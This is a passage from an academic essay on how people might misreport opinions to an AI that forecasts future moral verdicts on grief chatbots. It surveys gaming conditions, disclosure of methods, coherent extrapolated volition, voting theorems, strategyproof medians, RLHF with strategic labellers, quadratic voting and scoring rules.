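Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give four conditions that must all hold for knowledge of a rule to lead to serious gaming. The signal the rule relies on must be a loose enough proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. People must be able to change the signal, and doing so must be worthwhile for them. Changing the signal must also leave the thing it stands for unchanged.

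Their example is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it asks for ten hours of volunteering, anyone can qualify in a weekend. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, an applicant would have to put in 2,600 hours, which hardly anyone would do just to get the job. The long record is both more accurate evidence and harder to fake because it usually comes from devotion.

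A signal can be accurate and still easy to fake if its link with the truth is accidental. Cofone and Strandburg mention a gang's secret hideout, which identifies members perfectly until they learn that the police are watching and move elsewhere. Similarly, an AI might discover that people who use a certain hashtag nearly always turn against the chatbots within a year. Once opponents learned of this link, they could post the hashtag by the thousand.

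The table applies these conditions to six kinds of evidence about the chatbots. It is based on reasoning, because a proper ranking would require testing all six against verdicts reached many years later.

| Evidence | What it offers a forecast for 2046 | How easily people can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Present verdict | A starting point that leaves out later change | With one click |
| Prediction of one's own later verdict | Private doubts, mixed with hopes | With one click, and nobody can disprove it for years |
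| Prediction of other people's verdicts | What respondents have noticed around them | With one click, but surveys can soon expose a false short-term prediction |
| Reasons | A clue to which way opinion will drift | Easily if the AI counts ticks, less easily if it checks facts |
| Past behaviour | What people did before the AI mattered | Hardly at all, unless whoever keeps the records lies |
| Costly action | How strongly people feel and how much they can spend | At a price that the people with most to gain can best afford |

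People's predictions of their own verdicts address the forecaster's question directly, but they are easy to fake. A widow who rates the chatbots at 6 may already suspect that she will regret them. Only she can report that suspicion, which also makes a lie about it hard to detect. Asking people to predict their own rating a year ahead, and then asking for the rating when the year is up, would reveal honest mistakes, but the founder could simply report 10 both times.

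Predictions about others avoid this problem. If the AI asks the founder what the average rating in his town will be next year, it can check his answer by surveying a random sample of the town. He can still lie, but the survey will reveal it, and the AI could also pay him for accuracy.

Reasons are useful in a different way, because a factual claim is true or false whoever makes it. If the funeral director reports that mourners who use the chatbots stop seeing their friends, the AI can investigate the claim without deciding whether to trust him. The AI loses this protection if it only counts how many people tick "harm", as in the argument survey by Strimling and colleagues.

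Past behaviour is useful evidence because nobody can go back and change it. The share of customers who cancelled within a year, taken from a period before anyone knew about the AI, gives some indication of how people felt after trying the product. But the company keeps those records and has an obvious reason to alter them, so the forecaster should compare them with payment data from banks. The records also become outdated, and after the announcement people may act to influence the AI. Even genuine records can mislead, since a widow who talks to the imitation every evening and wishes she had never started would look like a satisfied customer.

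An AI that tries to deter lying by requiring money or effort from respondents can select the wrong people. In the earlier example with a million respondents, one exaggerated rating was worth $300 to the founder and 0.3 cents to a widower. If the AI charged $5 to submit a rating, the founder would pay and the widower would stay away. An hour-long questionnaire would have a similar effect. Such a requirement protects the forecast only if it is a greater burden for liars than for honest people. The five years of volunteering met this condition because devoted people would have done it anyway.

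A forecaster may do better with evidence that is harder to fake, even if it would be less accurate when everyone is honest. Suppose that present ratings would typically miss the later verdict by 1.5 points if everyone were honest, and that old payment records would miss by 2. If people exaggerate their ratings because the forecaster acts on them, and this adds a bias of 2 points, the ratings' typical error rises to √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points, and the records become the better guide. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about social networks, where the number of likes may predict a page's quality well but deserves little weight because it is easy to inflate.

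In the chatbot case, the most valuable step would probably be to survey a random sample before announcing that an AI will use the answers. This costs no more than surveying later, and respondents would not yet know there is an AI to influence. The forecaster would still need ratings collected after the announcement to track real changes of mind, but could look for misreports where those ratings suddenly differ from the earlier survey.

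### Whether to reveal the method

People need to know something about a rule to aim at it, but Hardt and colleagues warn that keeping the rule secret is a fragile defense, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. In the chatbot case, the government would have to publish the level every year. A company could compare the changes in the level with each year's surveys and petitions and estimate how much the surveys and the petitions each count.

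Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied what happens when people use the past in this way. In their model, people arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker can change the rule after each one. If the rule is public, people respond to it. If it is hidden, they respond to a weighted average of earlier rules, in which each rule counts *γ* times as much as the next one.

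Hiding the rule increased the number of mistakes the decision-maker made in the worst case. In some circumstances the number grew by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9, and in others by a factor of *k*, the largest number of different real profiles that can pass for the same one. This is partly because people who know a rule and can't satisfy it have no reason to alter their features, while people who have to guess the rule may alter them anyway, so the decision-maker sees more false evidence and learns less from each mistake.

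These worst-case results apply to decision-makers that don't use randomness, in situations where some rule would judge everyone correctly. They don't show that secrecy always backfires. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate a hidden rule from the data they can find. The difference in error between a hidden rule and a public one, called the *price of opacity*, can be positive or negative, according to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025).

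Keeping thresholds secret also burdens honest people. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) proves that hiding the thresholds for different groups generally raises the total burden of adapting to them, because people first aim for the wrong threshold and then have to adjust. For example, a mourner who believes the AI requires 29 hours of conversation, when 24 would be enough, spends five unnecessary hours talking.

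A decision-maker can also announce several possible rules without saying which one it will use. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says its job interview will cover either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at both are safe either way, but the others would have to prepare for both. In one simulation, a single public rule that took gaming into account classified 88.4% of people correctly. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. In another simulation, a little ambiguity also reduced the burden on qualified people, but more ambiguity raised it again.

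The simulated people in these tests acted only if they would succeed under every rule on the list, but real people might gamble on one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) allows for this by giving people beliefs about how likely each rule is, which they update when the decision-maker narrows the list. For the chatbots, the AI could announce that it will check each volunteer's experience through payment records, a follow-up interview or a relative's account, without saying which. A real mourner could pass any of these checks, but an impostor would have to prepare for all three.

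The public has a claim to know how it is governed, regardless of how secrecy affects accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg treat decision-makers as the public's agents, who may use secrecy to hide bias or careless work. New York City officials, for example, don't fully disclose how the school admissions lottery works, citing trade secrets and the fear that parents would game it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that courts and regulators should not accept such reasons without scrutiny, because people can't game a system's objectives, its training data or characteristics they are unable to change.

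The public seems to have an even stronger claim to know how a decision was made when the AI acts on a predicted moral verdict, because the government would be justifying a policy by what citizens will come to think. A bereaved man who loses access to his wife's voice for that reason should be able to find out how the prediction about him and his neighbours was made.

Cofone and Strandburg propose publishing error rates first, including how they differ between groups, and requiring more disclosure if the pattern looks suspicious. A twenty-year forecast has no error rate yet, so the AI would have to publish its record on one-year forecasts. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that inaccurate systems have the weakest case for secrecy. When a system makes many mistakes, people who adapt to it may correct as many errors as they introduce. This argument probably applies to forecasts of moral opinion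 decades ahead, because they are unlikely to be very accurate.

Few details need to stay secret. The government could publish what the AI predicts, the kinds of evidence it uses, the aggregation rule and the decision rule. It could withhold the names of the people in the next random sample and which check each volunteer will get, and let an independent auditor see both. Someone who knew these two details could cheat more easily, but nobody needs them to understand or challenge the policy.

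### Whether an idealised target removes the motive to lie

A more ambitious idea is to change what the AI predicts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these idealised wishes agree and leave matters open where they don't.

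In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred wants box B in the sense that matters. Likewise, someone may ask for few limits on the chatbots because they believe the conversations help people recover. If the conversations prolong grief instead, that person's idealised wish might be for tighter limits.

Yudkowsky does not discuss lying in surveys, but one of his aims is to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. One could extend the idea to false reports with an argument like this:

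1. The AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, whatever they say now.
2. A false report does not change what its author would want under those conditions.
3. The AI can work out what that is in spite of false reports.
4. So a false report does not change what the AI does, and nobody gains by making one.

The second premise is plausible, since clicking on 10 does not change the founder's idealised wish. The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might use a complete readout of a person's brain state, in which case it would hardly need reports. An AI without such a readout has to infer idealised wishes from ratings, conversations and behaviour, all of which people can shape.

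People can also influence the AI's factual beliefs. Suppose it concludes that well-informed people would endorse level 7 if the chatbots help mourners and level 3 if they harm them. If it considers both equally likely, it sets the level at 5. If a slanted study from the company then raises its estimate of the probability of benefit to 75%, it moves the level to 6, although nobody has misreported a moral judgment.

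Some details of the proposal could reward lying. Yudkowsky suggests that strong, settled wishes should count for more, so that a clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a confused one held by 60%. If the AI judged strength from what people say, people would gain by feigning certainty. He also wants the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If the AI counted blocking a new product as prevention, the funeral director would gain more by feigning horror than the founder would by feigning enthusiasm. Later in the essay, though, Yudkowsky doubts whether such rules belong in the starting design.

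The strongest defence of the third premise is that a sufficiently capable AI would detect the lies. It would know that the founder says 10 whatever he thinks, and it would learn about grief and regret from too many sources for any one company to distort them all. That may be right, but such an AI could also detect lies about ordinary opinion. This ability would remove the motive to lie, and it would help an AI that predicted the actual verdict of 2046 just as much. Yudkowsky adds a safeguard for cases where the AI lacks this ability. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop or consult its programmers instead of guessing. This limits the damage from confusion, though a consistent set of lies might not look chaotic.

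Idealisation offers some protection against manipulation, but not against false reports. An AI with an idealised target can discount support that a company won by hiding facts, provided the AI learns those facts, as in the case of the widow whose imitation husband kept praising the chatbots.

Even if nobody lied about their wishes, people could fight over the definition of the ideal. They might disagree, for example, about whether "knowing more" about the chatbots includes having lived with one for a year. Suppose informed people with that experience would endorse level 8, and those without it would endorse level 4. The founder would then gain far more from rewriting one clause of the definition than from exaggerating his rating, which raised the average by a third of a point in the nine-person example.

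Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, answers with an analogy. Two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass can still agree on how to measure it, especially before they know the result. Similarly, people with opposed moral views might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes as long as nobody knows the result in advance. Arbital also suggests that minorities need not seize control to protect what they care about. For example, if a few people strongly oppose cruelty to animals and the rest barely mind either way, the few should prevail.

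A comment on the Arbital page disputes that everyone would choose the same starting point. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, another might include all humans who have ever lived, and a rich person might prefer weights based on present influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Arbital replies that "everyone alive now" is the simplest group that includes all the people who could object. If those people want the dead or future generations to count, their idealised wishes can add those groups.

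How the AI combines people's wishes also matters. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to a bargaining scheme that starts from the option of making a random person dictator. If 1% of people really wanted to make everyone else miserable, the others would have to concede almost anything to avoid a 1% chance of that.

Arbital addresses one kind of strategy. It describes a procedure in which the idealised wishes of the people who built the AI can veto the result for humanity as a whole. To stop the idealised people from adjusting their wishes to get past the veto, the AI would delete any concern with getting past it from its model of them. But this removes strategy only from the idealised people, and the founder's false rating would already be in the data the AI used to model him.

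The reply from ignorance is also weaker for the chatbots than for humanity's distant future, because the founder can guess which definition would favour his company. A designer could restore some of that ignorance by fixing one definition for all new products and practices before anyone knows which of them the AI will judge. The founder might still push for "experience" to count, but that could later work against him if, for instance, people who had lived with a rival product came to prefer it.

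## Choosing how to combine the reports

An AI with good evidence still needs an aggregation rule to turn many reports into one decision. If it averages the reports, people gain by exaggerating, so a designer might look for a rule that never rewards exaggeration. Whether such a rule exists depends mostly on the kind of choice the AI faces.

### Why open-ended choices have no perfect rule

Suppose the AI has to pick one of three policies for the chatbots: a ban, sale under licence, or free sale. Of nine people, four want the ban and like free sale least, three want free sale, and two want licences but prefer free sale to a ban. If the AI picks the policy that the most people put first, the ban wins with four votes. The two who want licences can get a result they prefer by naming free sale instead, which then wins five to four.

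A runoff between the two leading policies removes that motive, because those two people can name licences first and still back free sale in the second round. But free sale then wins, which gives the supporters of a ban a reason to lie. If two of them name licences first, licences reach the runoff against free sale and win by six votes to three.

No further repair would make lying pointless in every case. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this, and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* for rules that pick one winner from three or more options without using chance, when people may rank the options in any order. At least one of these things is then true of the rule:

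- One particular person always gets their first choice.
- Some option can never win, whatever people report.
- Someone can sometimes gain by a false report.

With only two options, a majority vote gives people no reason to misreport, because voting for the option they like less can only help it win. With three, a vote also affects which options stay in contention, so people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting.

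A better questionnaire doesn't help, because Gibbard's proof covers any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome. It would apply even if the AI interviewed everyone for an hour. Putting a forecasting model between the reports and the decision doesn't help either. If the old surveys and other evidence are already fixed, the model still turns people's reports into one of three policies, and the theorem applies to that step.

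An AI that ignored people's reports would be strategyproof, since nothing they said could change its choice. Nobody would accept this in an election. A forecaster with excellent older evidence might, but such evidence is scarce for the chatbots.

The theorem doesn't establish how often lying helps the liar, and in many situations it may not. Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry anyway, including one that matters especially for a forecast. If people abandon an option because they think it can't win, nobody learns how popular it was. An AI trained on such reports would underestimate support for licences, perhaps for years.

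### How the median removes the reward for exaggeration

The main exception is when the options lie on a line, such as the levels from 0 to 10. Suppose each person has a favourite level and, on either side of it, prefers levels nearer to it. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The AI can then ask everyone for their favourite level and choose the *median*, the middle report when the reports are sorted from lowest to highest.

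In the earlier example, six people want level 4 and three want level 7. The median report, the fifth of the nine in order, is a 4, so the AI sets the level at 4. If a person who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the median stays at 4. In general, someone above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which pushes the level further from what they want. The three can't gain by lying together either, because the other six reports keep the median at 4.

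Averaging also gave 4 once both camps had exaggerated, but by then the AI received only 1s and 10s. Under the median, people have no reason to report anything but 4 and 7, so the reports show how close the two camps are.

The median achieves this by ignoring how far away the other reports are. If the three people at 7 sincerely wanted 10 instead, the level would still be 4. The median can also jump. If two of the people at 4 change their minds and join those at 7, it rises from 4 to 7, while the average of honest reports rises only from 5 to 5.67.

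A designer can soften the jumps. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for their favourite level, treat everyone alike and never choose a level when another would suit someone better and no one worse. He proved that the strategyproof ones all add some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of people, and take the median of these and the reported favourites.

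Suppose the designer adds eight ballots to the nine reports, spaced evenly at 1.11, 2.22 and so on up to 8.89, and takes the median of all seventeen. With six people at 4 and three at 7, the result is still 4. With five at 4 and four at 7, it is 4.44, the same result that averaging gave after everyone had exaggerated. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that evenly spaced ballots give the only strategyproof rule of this kind that is *proportional*. If a third of people want 10 and the rest want 0, a proportional rule gives 3.33, whereas the plain median gives 0.

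These guarantees concern what people *want* the AI to do, which may differ from what they believe is right. Under the median, no one gains by overstating what they want, but someone can still gain by reporting what they want instead of what they believe. The founder believes level 6 is right but wants 10 for the sake of his profits. Suppose four of the other eight people report 4 and four report 8. The median is 6 if he reports his belief but 8 if he reports 10, which is closer to what he wants.

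The guarantee also depends on preferences being single-peaked. A hospice nurse might favour a ban (0) and put no limits (10) second, because at middle levels only rich families could afford the licensed product. Suppose four of the eight other people report 5 and four report 10. If she honestly reports 0, the median is 5, the result she likes least. If she falsely reports 10, the median is 10, her second choice. As Conitzer and Walsh point out, rejecting ballots like hers would only force such people to misreport. A survey that asks for a single number has much the same effect, without anyone noticing.

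If the AI sets several things at once, such as the level and a minimum age for users, it can take a separate median for each. This works as long as the age a person prefers doesn't depend on the level. Many people would probably want a higher minimum age if the limits were loose, so their preferences wouldn't meet this condition.

### Four fake respondents

The median protects against people who misstate their own view, but not against people who answer more than once. If the founder adds four fake respondents who all report 10, bringing the total to thirteen reports, the median rises from 4 to 7. The average would have risen only from 5 to 6.54.

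The jump is so large because nobody's view lies between 4 and 7. If a million people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10, 10,000 fake 10s would raise the median and the average by about 0.05 of a point each. If most people were bunched around the middle, the median would move less than the average. So the median is most vulnerable to fake ratings when society has split into camps, which may also be when campaigns have the most reason to create fake ratings.

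Some rules do withstand fake identities. In *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011) looked for rules for choosing a level on a line under which no one can gain by using extra identities. If the rule must also treat everyone alike and never choose a level that everyone would agree to change, only one design is left. The designer fixes a default in advance. If the default lies between the lowest and highest reports, the AI keeps it, and otherwise the AI moves to the nearest report.

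With a default of 3, the nine honest reports give a level of 4, and adding any number of fake 10s doesn't change it. But the level moves away from the default only if everyone wants to move it in the same direction. If one person reported 2 and a million others reported 9, it would stay at 3. In a whole country there would always be someone on each side of the default, so the AI would never act on the reports.

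It therefore seems better to control who answers than to look for a rule that works when anyone can answer. The median keeps its advantage over the average if the forecaster draws a random sample and checks identities, but it offers little protection in an open consultation.

### When people teach an AI by comparing answers

Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers rather than give a number. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called labellers pick the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to infer what the labellers value and train the AI to produce more of it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who disagree and who lie to pull the AI towards their own preferences.

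In their model, each answer has measurable features, and each labeller gives every feature a weight. One of their examples can be adapted to the chatbots. One labeller cares only about comfort, and the other only about how clearly the imitation shows that it is a machine. Design A scores 0.5 on both features, while design B scores 0.75 on comfort and 0 on clarity. If both labellers answer honestly, the AI chooses A, whose total value to them is 1, compared with 0.75 for B.

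Now the first labeller answers as if they disliked clarity as much as they like comfort. The two labellers' weights on clarity cancel out, so the AI chooses B. The first labeller's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case where the damage is far worse, in which one labeller pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. The AI then picks an answer that has a lot of that feature but is almost worthless to everyone, including the liar, who gains only slightly. They prove this can happen under one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare. They show that labellers can also gain by lying under another, MaxMin-RLHF, but don't work out how bad the result could get.

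With *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy, so with a hundred labellers it may achieve only 1% of the possible benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method without randomness must follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it follows one labeller out of a hundred. That labeller's favourite answer is worthless to the other 99, but everyone likes a second answer almost as much as their own favourite. The method picks the first answer and loses nearly all of the possible benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to methods that use randomness.

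This worst case allows for every possible kind of preference, and the researchers avoid it by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately, along with a margin of uncertainty. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If the AI knew everyone's weights exactly, no one could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate them, a labeller can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks as labellers make more comparisons. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve that limit, provided they cover the full range of what the AI might do.

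The main assumption is that the AI can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That seems doubtful for the chatbots, since a more lifelike voice may increase both comfort and dependence. The features must also be known in advance, and each person's judgment must be a weighted sum of them.

Large groups raise two further problems. When the number of labellers doubles, each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error from growing. The proof that the method approaches the best policy also assumes that the median weight is close to the average weight in a large group, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If two thirds of people have a weight of 4 and one third have a weight of 7, the median is 4 and the average is 5, however many people answer.

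### Letting one random person decide

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. Gibbard (1977) addressed these in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proving that if people may have any preferences, every strategyproof rule amounts to a lottery over rules that only one person can affect and rules that can choose only between two fixed options.

A *random dictatorship* belongs to this family. The AI draws one person by lot and follows that person's report. A false report matters only if the person who made it is drawn, and then the truth would have served them better. With the nine people, the level is 4 with probability two thirds and 7 with probability one third, so the expected level is 5, the same as the average of the honest reports.

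Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply the idea to AI systems that make many decisions affecting several people. They prove that a single model whose answers vary from one request to the next can give everyone the same expected benefit as an actual lottery would, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

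Their paper also explains why ordinary RLHF rewards exaggeration. RLHF estimates how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. A labeller who would honestly choose the stricter of two answers seven times out of ten therefore gains by choosing it every time. If every labeller's honest choices were already that consistent, RLHF would amount to counting votes on each question, and labellers would gain nothing by lying.

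The loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit in theory. It is largest when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, because the lottery will usually pick someone from the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss in practice from four sets of real choices. The table shows the share of the best policy's benefit over a coin toss that random dictatorship loses. It also shows the average size of the majority, converted from the researchers' measure of agreement, which was the gap between the two sides.

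| Choices about | Average majority | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 83% | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 80% | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Whom a driverless car should spare | 71% | 41.8% |

The loss grows as agreement falls, but there are only four datasets, and the one on food comes from only 19 people. The comparison is also somewhat harsh, because its best policy relies on knowing everyone's true preferences. A rule that rewarded lying would also fall short of that policy once people began to lie.

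A more basic weakness is that a random person's view is an imprecise forecast. Even if society's later verdict were exactly 5, the AI would have set the level at 4 or 7, typically missing by 1.4 points. Such errors average out over thousands of small decisions, such as what each imitation may say in a given conversation, so they matter less there than when the AI sets a single level for a whole country.

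The next table compares the rules on the nine people, assuming single-peaked preferences. Its last column concerns lies about the level a person wants.

| Rule | Honest reports | Four fakes at 10 added | Can one person gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 6.54 | Yes |
| Median | 4 | 7 | No |
| Median with evenly spaced ballots | 4 | 5.38 | No |
| Default of 3 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Random dictatorship | 4 or 7, averaging 5 | 4, 7 or 10, averaging 6.54 | No |

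### Letting people show how strongly they feel

The median gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. If the AI asked people how strongly they felt, they would have an incentive to exaggerate. One way to discourage this is to ask many questions and limit how many strong answers each person can give.

Suppose the AI asks for a yes or no on four products: the chatbots, face recognition in shops, robot carers and AI-written school reports. Each person may mark one answer as strong, which makes it count as three votes instead of one. Six of the nine people are mildly against loosening the limits on chatbots, and three are strongly in favour. The three use their strong answers here and the six use theirs on other products, so loosening the limits wins by nine votes to six. If people could mark every answer as strong, they all would, and loosening the limits would lose by 18 to 9.

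The ration makes honesty worthwhile because someone who gives a strong answer on one question gives up the chance to give one on another. For example, suppose an extra vote is worth 6 to a widow on the chatbots, 2 on face recognition and 1 on each of the other products. Marking the chatbots gives her two extra votes worth a total of 12, while marking face recognition would give her two worth only 4.

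Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a general version of this result. People answer many similar questions, and the mix of their answers must match how common each kind of preference is in the population. They then do best by being as truthful as this requirement allows, and the loss from strategic behaviour becomes negligible as the number of questions grows. Groups can't gain by coordinating their answers either. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, correct an error in the original definition of approximate honesty but confirm that the share of lies still goes to zero.

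The number of questions matters because the budget itself forces people to lie in some of their answers. Suppose people feel strongly about a quarter of all questions, independently of one another. With four questions, the budget allows one strong answer, but many people will feel strongly about two or about none. With 400 questions, the budget allows 100, and the number a person feels strongly about will typically differ from that by about nine, so only around 2% of their answers have to be false. But few people would answer 400 questions about new technology carefully.

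*Quadratic voting* works with fewer questions and lets people express finer differences. Each person gets, say, 100 credits to buy votes, and the total cost on each question is the square of the number of votes bought. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each additional vote costs more than the last, which leads people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. The widow would do best to buy about 9.3 votes on the chatbots, 3.1 on face recognition and 1.5 on each of the other two. If every vote cost the same, she would put all her credits into the chatbots, and the AI would learn nothing about her other views.

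Both methods fail with people who care about only one question, and a budget does least to restrain the people with the largest outside interests. The founder has no use for a strong answer on school reports, so he gives up nothing by marking his answer on the chatbots as strong, however mild his moral judgment is. Under quadratic voting, he would spend all 100 credits on ten votes for the chatbots.

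Fake identities are another weakness, since each invented person gets their own budget. Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable because ten votes cost 100 credits under one name but only 10 credits in total when split across ten names. If people bought votes with real money instead of a fixed allowance, richer people could also buy more votes than poorer people.

Budgets can mislead a forecaster even when nobody has an outside interest, because people save their strong answers for questions that look close. If a ban seems certain, the chatbots' keenest supporters may use their credits elsewhere, and the AI would wrongly infer that they don't care. How strongly people feel today may also be a poor guide to what their children will think. A designer who wants to give strong answers extra weight should first check on past issues whether strongly held views lasted longer or spread further than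 mild ones.

### When the minority is right about the future

Rules that resist manipulation mostly do so by limiting the influence of unusual reports. This does little harm in an election, where a small minority is supposed to lose, but it is a bigger problem in forecasting, because a view that few people hold now may later become the majority view. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought same-sex marriages should be legally valid rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, so an AI that followed the majority in 1996 would have failed to predict the change.

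Suppose the AI surveys 100 people about the chatbots. Ninety have never used one and say 3. Ten have talked to an imitation of a dead relative for a year and say 8. The median is 3, and the average is 3.5. A rule that drops the highest and lowest tenth of the reports also gives 3, because it discards the reports of all ten people with experience. If everyone will have used the chatbots by 2046 and will react as these ten did, the right forecast is 8.

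But if the ten are company staff posing as mourners, the right forecast may be 3. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no aggregation rule that uses only the numbers can distinguish them. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the ten are early holders of the future view, and otherwise expects opinion to stay at 3, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 4.5. That forecast depends almost entirely on the 30%, which the forecaster has to estimate from knowledge of who the ten are and why they hold their view.

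The direction in which people change their minds is often more informative than how many hold each view. Imagine that the AI asks the same 1,000 people in two successive years whether they support loose limits. In the first year, 100 do and 900 don't. By the second, 36 of the 900 have become supporters and one of the 100 has become an opponent. If 4% of opponents and 1% of supporters kept switching every year, support would pass 50% after about 17 years and reach 55% after 20, so the view held by only 10% of people in the first year would have been the best guide to the majority view in 2046.

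This evidence is also easier to distort than a simple count. Suppose 18 of the 100 supporters claim to be opponents in the first year and tell the truth in the second. The AI then counts 54 converts instead of 36, and its forecast for twenty years ahead rises from 55% to 66%. These 18 people make up less than 2% of the panel and could shift a count of present support by less than 2 percentage points, yet they moved the forecast by 11.

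Any rule that responds to the first signs of change also responds to people who fake those signs, so the forecaster can't avoid this conflict by choosing a cleverer formula. But the forecaster can give unusual reports more weight when they are supported by evidence that is hard to fake, such as old payment records.

### When a higher report lowers the forecast

The median is strategyproof when the AI sets the level at the median. If the AI instead treats the median as a forecast and then decides how to act on it, the median may no longer be strategyproof.

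The trend forecast doubles the second survey's result and subtracts the first. Suppose the AI uses medians instead of averages, and that of nine people, four want level 4, one wants 5 and four want 7. If everyone is honest, both medians are 5, and so is the forecast. Now suppose one person who wants 7 reports 1 in the first survey. The first median drops to 4, the second stays at 5, and the forecast rises to 6. The false report moves the level one point closer to what that person wants, which is more than they could gain by concealment under averages.

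A lower report can also raise the forecast if the model has learned that rapid growth in support tends to provoke a backlash. Supporters would then have reason to understate their support.

Even when a model's prediction always moves in the same direction as the reports, honesty can be unwise. Suppose the AI predicts that opinion will drift upwards and sets the level two points above the median report. Of nine people, four report 4, four report 8 and one wants level 7. If that person reports 7, the AI sets the level at 9. If they report 5, it sets the level at 7. This problem is less serious than when the direction varies, because each person still has one best report whatever the others do, which is two points below the level they want. A forecaster who knows this can add the two points back, but no such simple correction exists when the direction varies.

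A forecasting model trained on data could raise its forecast in response to one person's higher rating and lower it in response to another's, and its designers may not know which it will do. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review attempts to train aggregation rules that discourage lying, mostly for auctions. The usual method is to search for the most profitable lie during training and penalise the rule for rewarding it. If the search misses that lie, the rule appears strategyproof in training but fails against someone who finds it. An and Du describe such incentive properties as fragile, particularly when conditions change.

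Moulin's fixed ballots let the forecaster use a prediction without losing the guarantee. The forecaster first makes the prediction from evidence that the respondents can no longer affect, such as surveys from before the announcement. It then enters the prediction as several fixed ballots and takes the median of these ballots and people's current reports. If the prediction is 6, adding two such ballots to the nine original reports leaves the level at 4, and adding four raises it to 6. Since the ballots don't depend on the current reports, no one can gain by misstating the level they want.

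The more the designer trusts the prediction over present opinion, the more ballots the designer gives it. With eight ballots for nine people, the prediction decides the level unless all nine are on the same side of it. This is the rule that Todo and colleagues found to withstand fake identities, with the prediction as its default. It keeps that protection only if the number of ballots rises with the number of respondents, which would leave present opinion with almost no influence. The prediction will also go out of date, and people who know that a new survey will supply the next ballots have a reason to lie in that survey.

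## Paying respondents and forecasters to be honest

Under the median, the founder has no reason to misstate the level he wants, but he also has no reason to reveal the level he believes is right. Paying for accuracy can give him a reason. It can also get people to think before they answer, which no aggregation rule does. How well payment works depends on whether anyone can check the answers and on how much people care about what the AI does with them.

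### Scoring rules

Suppose the AI asks people how likely it is that most adults in their town will support loose limits on the chatbots next year, and then surveys the town to find out. A simple scheme would pay each person $50 times the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes the chance is 60% would expect to earn $26 by saying so and $30 by saying 100%, so many people would claim to be certain when they weren't.

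A *scoring rule* sets the payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. It is *proper* if, judged by a person's own beliefs, no other forecast has a higher expected payment than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a lower one. The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier rule:

payment = *b* − *b* × (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the most anyone can earn. With *b* at $50, the person who believes the event has a 60% chance expects $38 for an honest forecast, $37.50 for saying 70% and $30 for saying 100%. Shifting a forecast by *d* from what the person believes lowers the expected payment by *b* × *d*², so small lies cost very little, such as half a cent for a shift of one percentage point.

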